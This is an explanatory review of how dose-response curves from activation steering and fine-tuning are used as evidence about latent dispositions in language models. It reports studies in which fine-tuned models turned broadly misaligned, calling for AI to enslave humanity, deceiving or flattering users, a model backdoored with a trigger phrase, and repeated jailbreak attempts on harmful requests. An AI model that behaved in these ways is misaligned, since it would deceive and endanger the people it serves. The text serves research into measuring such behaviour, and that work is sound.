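# Dose-response curves as evidence about latent dispositions in language models

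## What are the dose, the response and the latent disposition?

A dose-response curve shows how a system's behaviour changes as an intervention on it gets stronger. For example, Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, added a fixed direction to the internal activity of OLMo-2-7B, a small open language model, and repeated the run at increasing strengths. The measured response, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.995 at a strength of 30 and −0.005, effectively zero, at 43.

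The dose is the measured amount of an intervention, and the response is the measured behaviour at that dose. A latent disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under suitable conditions, and a model can have one even when the behaviour is absent. Pharmacologists have fitted dose-response curves for drugs for about a century. Researchers who study language models have adopted these curves because a model may have tendencies that ordinary testing never reveals, and the way a behaviour appears as the dose increases looks like evidence about them.

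### Where a dose enters a language model

Given a text, a language model computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such choices. Some experimenters remove chance by always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

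The model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activations exist only while the model runs, and they differ from text to text. The model's weights, which only training changes, are billions of stored numbers that determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's.

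An experimenter can intervene at several points, and the dose depends on which one. Steering changes the model's activations during a run, and its dose is the number that multiplies the change. An experimenter can also put examples of a behaviour in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the dose is then the number of examples. Neither method changes the weights, so the effect ends with the run.

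Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a dataset much smaller than the original one. The dose can be the number or share of examples of a particular kind in the data, or the number of training steps. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) is the best-known demonstration of what such a dose can do. It reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model was then asked a small set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. A judge model rated about 20% of its answers as misaligned, for instance those saying that AI should enslave humanity, and none of the original GPT-4o's. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a computer-security class. Emergent misalignment has since become the general name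 for broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Steering gives the finest control over the dose, and it needs the most explanation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the usual recipe with the example of code safety. Take one set of safe prompts and one set of malicious prompts, run both through the model, and record the activations at one chosen layer. The average over the safe prompts is μ₊ and the average over the malicious ones is μ₋. The steering vector is the difference between them:

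v = μ₊ − μ₋

To steer the model on a new prompt, the experimenter replaces the activations h at that layer as the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) on safe prompts and (1, 2) on malicious ones, the vector would be (2, −1). A strength of 2 would then move an activation of (0, 4) to (4, 2). A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction.

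The reason to expect this arithmetic to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for a concept, moving along the concept's direction adds more of the concept, and α measures how much. But almost any two sets of prompts have different average activations, so subtracting them yields a vector whether or not the model has a concept that matches the experimenter's label. The vector also depends on the choice of the second set. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish a contrastive set, whose members express the opposite of the trait, from a random set, whose members lack it. The two will generally produce different vectors for what the experimenter calls the same trait.

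The simplest control is a run without steering (α = 0). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) combines this with greedy decoding, so that any difference between two outputs comes from α alone. A stricter control steers with random vectors. If a behaviour rises as fast along a random direction as along the trait's direction, its rise is poor evidence about the trait. Pinto used at least five random directions of matched length for each curve. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studies sycophancy (agreeing with users because they are users), averaged over ten random directions.

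A value of α means little outside the experiment that defines it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the effects of the critical-role vectors differed most from those of random vectors at a coefficient of 2,000 on Google's Gemma, but some conditions on Alibaba's Qwen had already degraded at 500. The highest doses in Pinto's experiments ranged from 13 on one model to 4,096 on another. To make doses more comparable, *Genesis Steering* (2026) scales every vector to length 1 and adjusts for the typical size of activations at the layer where the vector is added. The resulting dose is still specific to one layer of one model. A nominal dose of 10 becomes 13.6 on Tülu-3-8B and 11.4 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

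The response needs to be defined as carefully as the dose. Many studies use a second model to label each answer, then plot the share of answers that show the behaviour. *Genesis Steering* does this for 100 prompts per benchmark and reports, alongside each rate, the share of answers that were degenerate or off topic. Other studies use the tested model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. *Playing Devil's Advocate* plots both a sycophancy rate and an average sycophancy logit from a single sweep of doses. The two curves can differ in shape because a rate must stay between 0 and 1, while a logit has no such limits.

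### Three shapes

A monotonic curve never changes direction as the dose rises. It may climb or fall, gently or steeply. A thresholded curve stays nearly flat up to some dose and then changes sharply. Researchers locate this change with an onset dose, the smallest dose at which the response passes a level they fixed in advance. In an overshooting curve, the response rises to a peak, then falls or gives way to different behaviour as the dose keeps rising. The categories overlap, since a thresholded curve is often monotonic. An overshooting curve can also look monotonic if researchers stop increasing the dose too soon.

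Expression of a trait scales monotonically with steering strength for some traits in some models, but not for all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) omits this qualification when it summarises the work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found several kinds of curve when it steered one model for five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose and then dropped sharply. For eagerness to use tools, moderate strengths made the model perform worse, while at high strengths its formatting broke down before it settled into a new, stable way of behaving. For persistence and risk calibration, more steering suppressed the model's main behaviour, which was to ask the user, without producing another behaviour in its place.

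The shape of a dose-response curve can suggest a mechanism but may not be enough to establish it. A steady rise suggests a graded quantity, a threshold suggests a switch, and a peak suggests damage to the model. Pharmacologists have long experience with these inferences.

### What pharmacologists measure

The standard curve has four parameters. In the form that Kinnunen, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally*, give it, the response R at dose d is

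R(d) = Eₘₐₓ + (E₀ − Eₘₐₓ) / (1 + (d / EC₅₀)ᵏ)

E₀ is the response without any drug. Eₘₐₓ is the response the curve approaches at very high doses (a ceiling, or a floor for an inhibitor). EC₅₀ is the dose at which the response is halfway between E₀ and Eₘₐₓ. The exponent k, called the Hill slope, sets the steepness of the curve. Moving the response from 10% to 90% of its range takes an 81-fold increase in dose when k = 1 but only a threefold increase when k = 4, which would look like a threshold on most plots. Steepness varies continuously with k, so there is no natural line between steady and thresholded curves.

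Pharmacologists distinguish potency from efficacy. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines potency in its glossary entry *potency* as the dose needed to produce an effect of a given size, compared with a standard. The University of Edinburgh's *Glossary terms* defines efficacy through the different responses that drugs produce when they occupy the same number of receptors, the proteins to which they bind. On a plot, a change in potency shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of efficacy usually lowers its maximum. A more potent drug has a lower EC₅₀, the dose that produces half the maximum response. Buchwald (2025), in *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors*, points out that this maximum is each drug's own. A drug with a very low EC₅₀ can therefore still have little effect. For example, if a drug can reach only 60% of the full response, its EC₅₀ is the dose at which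 it produces 30%.

Pinto applied this distinction to steering, comparing the same models in ordinary chat and as agents that use software tools. For Gemma-3-12B, the half-maximal strength was about 2,320 in chat and 1,434 in the agent setting, or 62% as much. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. The fitted ceilings hardly differed between the settings, although Pinto does not infer from this that the achievable effects were equal. Earlier work had summarised such comparisons by a single ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at one chosen strength. That ratio cannot distinguish a curve that has shifted along the dose axis from one that has stretched. On Llama, it ran from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the strength. Llama at a strength of 9 and Qwen2.5-7B at 53 gave nearly the same ratio, 1.00 and 1.04, although their half-maximal doses had shifted in opposite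 directions.

### One curve, many mechanisms

A full curve settles that question more often than a single point does, though it still seldom identifies the mechanism that produced it. Frank (2013), in *Input-output relations in biological systems*, shows that the curve's steepness is k = 1 when one signal molecule activates its target and k = 2 when the reaction needs two molecules at once. But a signal that speeds up two successive steps of a pathway can multiply its own effect in the same way, and so can some kinds of positive feedback. Many researchers use the equation simply because it fits their data, whatever the underlying mechanism.

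Averaging causes a second ambiguity, which applies almost unchanged to language models. Wang (2024), in *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve*, models an organism whose cells each respond fully or not at all, each at its own threshold. The responses of many cells add up to a smooth S-shaped curve. This model fitted insulin data as well as the conventional one, which attributes the smoothness to molecular binding, and each model could reproduce the other's simulated data almost perfectly. Kinnunen and colleagues simulated four quite different populations of cancer cells, including one with a small drug-resistant minority, and the four average curves were practically identical. In another simulation, with steeply responding cells, fewer than 5% of the cells had a slope like the one fitted to the average.

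Averaging over prompts can hide abrupt changes, just as averaging over cells can. If each of 100 prompts flips the model's answer abruptly at a different dose, the average rate will climb smoothly because the prompts vary. Kinnunen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring individual cells. *Genesis Steering* does the same with prompts, looking for the lowest dose that cleanly flips the answer to each one.

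A dose-response curve can also level off well before the drug's receptors are saturated. Buchwald cites measurements on guinea-pig intestine in which histamine produced close to the full response while occupying about 2% of its receptors, because later stages of the signalling chain amplified the signal. Likewise, a behaviour rate of 100% need not mean that the underlying disposition is near its maximum.

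A fall in response at high doses does not prove poisoning. *BI 905711, a TRAILR2/CDH17 Bispecific Antibody, Alone or with Chemotherapy* describes a cancer drug that works by pulling receptors together. In some cell lines, its effect weakened above an optimal concentration. The proposed explanation, which does not involve general toxicity, is that at high concentrations the antibodies each bind a target separately and no longer link the receptors. *Species-Specific Structural Requirements of Alpha-Branched Trehalose Diester Mincle Agonists* describes compounds that stimulate an immune receptor. The researchers suspected that dying cells explained a similar drop, which they could test only by measuring cell survival separately. Some compounds did kill cells at the top doses, but survival did not clearly track the response.

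### Dispositions, masks and mimics

So far the curve has been evidence about mechanisms, which are different from dispositions. Philosophers have argued for decades over what it takes to have a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest analysis, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine endorsed. It holds that an object is disposed to do M (the manifestation) in condition C (the stimulus condition) if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this analysis, a glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile because it would break if someone struck it.

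This conditional analysis faces three kinds of counterexample. With a mask, the disposition is present but something blocks its manifestation. A glass inside packing material is still fragile, but it would not break if struck. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison that remains disposed to kill even when the victim could take an antidote. With a mimic, the manifestation occurs without the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of somebody who hates styrofoam and tears a dish apart on hearing it struck, so the dish would break if struck even though it is not fragile. With a fink, the test itself changes what the object is disposed to do. C. B. Martin's example is a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it.

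Each has a plausible counterpart in experiments on language models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may mask a readiness to comply, which steering against refusal would then expose. Strong steering along a vector may mimic a trait by forcing certain words out of a model that has no tendency to produce them. Fine-tuning may act like the device on the wire and create the tendency it was meant to detect. A rising curve is compatible with all of these, so researchers need separate tests of whether a disposition was there before the intervention.

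Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis. Choi and Gundersen defend it by specifying the stimulus strictly. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not simply when struck. Lewis requires instead that the object have some intrinsic property which, if the object kept it, would combine with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. This handles the wire example, but critics reply that masks and mimics are still counterexamples. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, holds that no conditional account handles every counterexample and uses causal models instead. Whichever account is right, specifying the stimulus strictly is useful for language models. A model that produces insults at a steering strength of 30 is trivially disposed to produce insults when steered at that strength. People want to know whether it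 is also disposed to produce them in response to a more ordinary stimulus.

They also want to know how strong it is, and a single conditional can't express degrees. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, count comparisons ("this cup is more fragile than that one") among five further problems for conditional analyses. Their own account replaces the single conditional with a vast number of them, one for each fully specific case in which the stimulus occurs. An object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of those cases, and the larger the proportion, the stronger the disposition. Context helps determine what counts as suitable. This account also handles the packed glass and the styrofoam-hater, since the glass would break in plenty of other cases of being struck and the dish would not.

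A behaviour rate over a set of test prompts closely resembles one of these proportions, which are the most natural way to make sense of a model being more or less disposed to something. The same objections therefore apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases, or to decide how much weight a far-fetched case deserves beside a likely one. An evaluator who writes 100 prompts has settled the weighting by writing those prompts. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that the cases have to be maximally specific, which leaves a very large space to sample from. The account must also allow for chance. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, describes dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them when the stimulus occurs. A model that samples its tokens at random and gives a harmful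 answer one time in five fits that description.

### Representing, tending and showing

Suppose steering makes a model flatter its users. Someone might conclude that the model can represent flattery, that it tends to flatter, or that it would flatter people in ordinary use, but these three claims need different evidence.

The least demanding claim is that a model represents a trait. A model trained on human writing needs some way to tell flattery from frankness, if only to predict what comes next in a conversation, and its activations may carry that distinction even if its own answers don't lean either way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how far apart the activations on positive and negative examples were for 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relation between that distance and how well steering worked. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe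 Vectors* used probes, which are simple predictors that read a trait from activations. The probe for risk calibration explained 79.5% of the variance, but steering could not redirect that behaviour. Steering did work for deference, whose probe explained less of the variance (73.7%). Being able to read a trait in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model will act on it.

The claim that the model tends towards flattery is about how often it flatters, mostly without steering. A dose-response curve can support this claim if flattery begins to increase at small doses along the flattery vector but not along random ones, and if the answers remain coherent. The curve is much weaker evidence if flattery appears only at doses so large that they would disrupt the model whatever the vector's direction. For this claim, the half-maximal dose is more informative than the maximum response,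 provided the experimenter scales the doses to the normal size of the activations.

Ordinary use corresponds to a single point on the curve, dose zero, with the prompts that people actually send. Steered answers, however many, cannot replace a measurement at that point. A real tendency may stay masked there, and a behaviour may appear for reasons unrelated to the trait that the vector was supposed to capture. The steered part of the curve can at best indicate how large a push it takes to move the model from its normal state to the behaviour. The size of that push also depends on the setting. On Pinto's figures, a strength that produces well under half the full effect on Gemma in a chat window produces more than half when the same model works as an agent.

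## Can the measurement create or hide a threshold?

A threshold on a plot may come from the model or from the way an experimenter measures it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and an intervention acts on this choice in the simplest possible way. Each unit of dose m adds the same amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence:

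log-odds = −6 + 2m

A log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ), which gives these values:

| Dose m | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour | Answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | without the behaviour |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | without the behaviour |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | without the behaviour |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | with the behaviour |

The log-odds rise in a straight line, and the intervention does the same thing to the model at every dose. Yet the probability seems to have a threshold, since the first unit of dose adds less than 2 percentage points and the fourth adds 38. Greedy decoding produces a pure step at a dose of 3. The onset dose also depends on the probability the experimenter chooses to count as onset. It is 0.7 for a level of 1%, 1.9 for 10% and 3 for 50%.

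Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a reason to prefer logit difference over probability. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them matter. Each component of a language model adds its output to a running sum, so it can easily shift the difference between two answers' logits by a fixed amount, but not a probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can change a study's findings. In an experiment on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the relative effect of one token position was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 in logit difference.

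Log-odds can also mislead, because an intervention that merely damages the model pushes it towards guessing. In the example above, guessing would raise the log-odds from −6 to 0 and the probability from 0.25% to 50% without any tendency towards the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out the same problem for logit differences and advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether one became more likely or the other only became less likely.

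### Pass-or-fail scoring and the dispute over emergence

The best-known argument that a metric can create a threshold is about model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and large ones had, often with a sharp jump in between. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a correct answer needs L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly pᴸ. For a five-digit sum, as p rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 points, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls by half a digit at each step. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false, but the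 predicted curves still resembled the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can create an apparent threshold, using arithmetic problems and four models of the GPT-3 family. Accuracy jumped as model size increased, but scoring the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting showed a smooth improvement. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the correct option is the model's top choice. The same distortion could arise in research on dispositions if a judge counts an answer as harmful only when every step of the instructions would work, because this applies a pass-or-fail test to a long string of tokens.

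Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and plotted performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The same bend appeared when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

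This reply is stronger than it may look. A probability near zero hardly responds to a change in log-odds, but a probability of 25% responds about three-quarters as fast as one of 50%, so the flat stretch is not simply the bottom of an S-shaped curve. Gains on some questions could still have cancelled losses on others. The Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), another continuous measure, had already begun to fall before the bend, although Du and colleagues argue that such a fall need not mean better performance. Their claim is also weaker than a claim of a jump, because they found a gradual climb from a definite starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics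 and in the losses on individual examples. It is still unknown which of these reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### Judges and their cut-offs

Studies of emergent misalignment usually ask a judge model to rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) applied this rule to 50 answers to each of eight questions.

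A cut-off can make a steady decline look like a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a binary score measures only how often a continuous quantity passes a fixed value. Suppose the average alignment score falls by 10 points with each unit of dose, from 70 to 20, and individual answers are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers scoring below 30 is then close to zero at the first two doses, and 2%, 16%, 50% and 84% at the next four. With a cut-off of 50, the share would reach 50% two doses earlier.

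The distortion gets worse if the judge uses only a few of the available scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored existing answers under different rules. For a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on legal data, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned, so about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. In a dose-response experiment, a group of answers that large could cross the cut-off between one dose and the next and look like a sudden change in the model.

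The remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using its top choice. If the judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20, the answer receives 26. With this method, Gupta and colleagues got 32.71% under either rule. But different judges can still disagree. On answers from another model, changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. A curve assembled from studies with different judges may therefore contain jumps unrelated to dose.

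*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), which shares three authors with Gupta's paper, has the most thorough test of the cut-offs. Its benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Two judge models score every answer with the probability-weighted method. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, then recomputed the results for every combination of three coherence cut-offs (30, 50 and 70) and five alignment cut-offs (10 to 50).

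The ranking of the models hardly changed. Its average correlation with the ranking under the standard cut-offs was 0.984, and the lowest correlation, 0.976, corresponds to two neighbouring models swapping places. Effect sizes can change even when the ranking doesn't, so the variation in each model's overall score across the fifteen combinations was also measured. The standard deviation was between 3% and 12% of the mean for seven of the eight models. The eighth model's score was too close to zero for a relative measure to be meaningful. Using a coarser scale also made little difference. When one judge used scores from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100, only 3.1% of its verdicts changed.

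These results support comparisons between models given the same training. They are less informative about the shape of a curve, because each model received only one dose of each dataset. A ranking of models can be stable even when the onset dose changes with the cut-off, as it does in the bell-curve example.

### Floors, ceilings and rare behaviour

Because a rate has limits at both ends, the same push has less room to show itself near either one. Domingues and colleagues correct for the upper limit by dividing each increase by the headroom, the distance between the original rate and 100%:

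Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A corrected shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The correction matters most for deception, which was already common in the original models. On average across the datasets, the deception rate rose by 35 percentage points in Gemma-3-12B and 27 points in Ministral-3-14B. Ministral started at 58% and Gemma at 40%, and after the correction Ministral's shift was larger, at 0.64 against 0.59. Because the correction can reverse a comparison, the paper also reports the base rates and the uncorrected differences.

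Dividing by the headroom does not correct for the floor. In the example at the start of this section, each unit of dose adds 2 to the log-odds, but the corrected shift is 0.016 for the first unit and 0.76 for the fourth. The correction is useful for comparing behaviours that start at different rates, but it does not remove the curvature that the probability scale introduces.

Small samples make the low end of the curve look even flatter. If an experimenter collects ten answers at each dose in that example, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is 98% at dose 0, 83% at dose 1 and 28% at dose 2. A typical result would be 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9 instances out of ten, which looks like a threshold. With 100 answers per dose, the chance of missing the behaviour at dose 1 drops to 16%. In arithmetic tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, small models that had seemed wholly unable to do the sums scored above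 chance, even on exact match, once there were enough questions.

A model can have a real tendency that never appears even in a larger sample. One of Saxena's models, fine-tuned on harmful medical answers that all followed a trigger phrase, gave no misaligned answers out of 400 when the prompt lacked the phrase. If the answers were independent, that result would be compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, three times the 0.25% starting rate in the example. The answers came from only eight questions, so the uncertainty is greater. An experimenter who knows the exact wording of interest can compute its probability from the model's logits instead of sampling, and so detect a rate of 0.25% directly. This is much harder for a broad behaviour such as deception, which can take countless forms.

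### Averaging over prompts and training runs

The curve in the opening example could also come from a model that switches abruptly on each prompt, but at different doses for different prompts. Suppose it has switched on 1 of 400 prompts at dose 0, 7 by dose 1, 48 by dose 2, 200 by dose 3 and 352 by dose 4. The average rates are 0.25%, 1.75%, 12%, 50% and 88%, practically the same as before. The shape of this average curve reflects how much the switching dose varies between prompts.

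The experimenter can easily tell the two models apart by repeating each prompt. At dose 3, a model that changes gradually will show the behaviour in about half of its answers to each prompt. The other model will show it every time on 200 of the prompts and never on the other 200.

Averaging can change the mathematical form of a curve. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at each of a set of problems. The average success rate approached 100% slowly, along a power law. This was odd, because if a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed that individual problems did follow the exponential, and that the power law came from the spread of p across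 problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, that average is still 10%, while the failure rate for a problem with p = 0.5 is 0.2%. The few problems with a tiny p account for nearly all of the remaining failures.

The same analysis was applied to repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law, which fits the explanation, because every request eventually succeeded against it and so it had no group of extremely resistant prompts. The number of attempts is not a dose, since repeating an attempt doesn't change the model, but the same arithmetic applies to dose-response curves. If a behaviour rate rises slowly towards 100% at high doses, the reason may be that a few prompts barely respond to the dose while the rest switched at much lower doses.

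Direct evidence that a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes comes from ordinary training, where the dose is the number of training steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens and found that it tends to drop within a short stretch of training. These drops happen at very different times for different tokens, so the total loss looks smooth. The published examples were chosen for their clear signal, so they can't establish how common such clean drops are. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways and found breakthroughs in the groups that the overall loss concealed.

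Training runs also differ from one another. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, varied the share of MMLU questions in the data used to train a small Qwen model. They ran the training 80 times at each share, resetting the model's last layers to different random values each time. At a share of 5%, most runs scored close to zero because the model had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or better. The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous loss, so pass-or-fail scoring had not created it.

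An experimenter with one run per dose could therefore see a sudden jump whose location depends partly on chance. The average over many runs would rise more smoothly, because the dose changes the probability that a run succeeds. Zhao and colleagues present this as a challenge to both sides of the emergence dispute, because individual runs do jump, but not always at a fixed threshold. Averaging over runs can also produce a false reversal. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

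### What a real threshold must survive

The first test is to score the same answers on a continuous measure, preferably log-odds, because a probability can bend even though it is continuous. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a demanding version of this test for model size, which works equally well for dose. The experimenter fits the continuous measure below the apparent threshold, predicts where it will cross the pass mark, and compares that prediction with the observed jump. In the opening example, the log-odds at doses 0, 1 and 2 predict a crossing at dose 3, exactly where greedy decoding flips, so the flip doesn't require an abrupt change in the model. If the continuous measure itself departs abruptly from its earlier trend, the scoring rule can't be the explanation.

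The threshold must also appear at similar doses in the curves for individual prompts. If prompts switch at widely scattered doses, each has a threshold, but the model as a whole does not. When the dose is an amount of training, the same check requires several runs at each dose.

Finally, the doses must be close together. In the example, the probability rises from 12% to 50% between doses 2 and 3. A measurement at 2.5 would give 27%, splitting the rise into two smaller ones. If the behaviour instead switched on at a threshold, the whole rise would stay on one side of the new dose each time the experimenter halved the gap. Doses that increase tenfold are especially misleading. If every added example raised a behaviour rate by 0.1 percentage points, then 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would give 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and this proportional effect would look like a sudden rise on a logarithmic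 dose axis. Finer spacing also requires more answers at each dose. With 100 independent answers, a true rate of 27% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, which is enough to obscure the smaller steps.

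## Does behaviour rise steadily as a steering vector is strengthened?

On average, behaviour usually rises steadily if the steering is weak or moderate and the experimenter measures the response in logits. Responses to individual inputs are much less regular, and for some traits nearly half of them move in the wrong direction.

### The slope of the curve

A widely used summary of the average curve comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each dataset tests one trait, such as a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The response to a question is a difference between two logits:

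m = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

If the model has to choose one of the two, m is the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait. Tan and colleagues averaged m over the test questions at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line by least squares. They call the slope of this line the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the usual formula for a slope reduces to

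s = Σ α m(α) / 7

where 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 7.

The slope is a poor guide to the shape of the curve. If m stayed at 0 up to a strength of 1 and then jumped to 4 at 1.5, the steerability would be 0.86, the same as if m had risen steadily by 0.86 per unit of strength. A single summary number also depends on how the experimenter combines the doses. For Llama-3.1-8B, Pinto's ratio of agent to chat effects was 1.11 at the highest dose but 0.97 over all doses.

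Slopes for different traits are also hard to compare because Tan and colleagues left each vector at its natural length, so a strength of 1 is a bigger push for some traits than for others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how much this length varies across 36 similar datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average of many differences between paired activations, so it was short when those differences pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled. The individual differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. A trait's low slope may therefore be partly due to a smaller push at the same nominal strength.

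### A model's verdicts on its own answers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, avoided this problem by measuring the dose against the model's normal variation. They had four models answer questions from standard benchmarks, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The steering vector was the average activation for answers that were actually correct minus the average for incorrect ones. They added it three-quarters of the way through the layers at seven doses between −1 and 1, where one unit is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. A dose of one unit therefore keeps a typical activation within a range that the model often reaches without steering.

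The response was the logit of the reply meaning "correct" minus the logit of the reply meaning "incorrect". Jang and colleagues computed the vector from prompts that asked for Yes or No, then tested it on two further formats. In one, A meant correct and B incorrect, and in the other the letters were swapped. These are the averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset:

| Reply meaning "correct" / "incorrect" | Logits per unit of dose | Same, with shuffled labels | Same, along random directions | Rise in "correct" verdicts from dose −1 to 1 |
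|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 2.39 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 9.3 points |
| A / B | 1.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 4.3 points |
| B / A | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 2.7 points |

The slope was positive in all 14 combinations for the first two formats and in 13 for the third. Shuffling the labels almost eliminated the slope. This is a stricter control than a random direction because it applies the same procedure to the same activations and removes only the link to correctness.

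The last column looks small beside the first. Under Yes/No, going from −1 to 1 adds about 4.8 logits. For a verdict that is evenly balanced without steering, that would raise the probability of "correct" from 8% to 92%. Yet the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points, so most verdicts must have started too far from even for a change of this size to flip them. A plot of the verdicts alone would have been nearly flat, even though the logits show a consistent effect.

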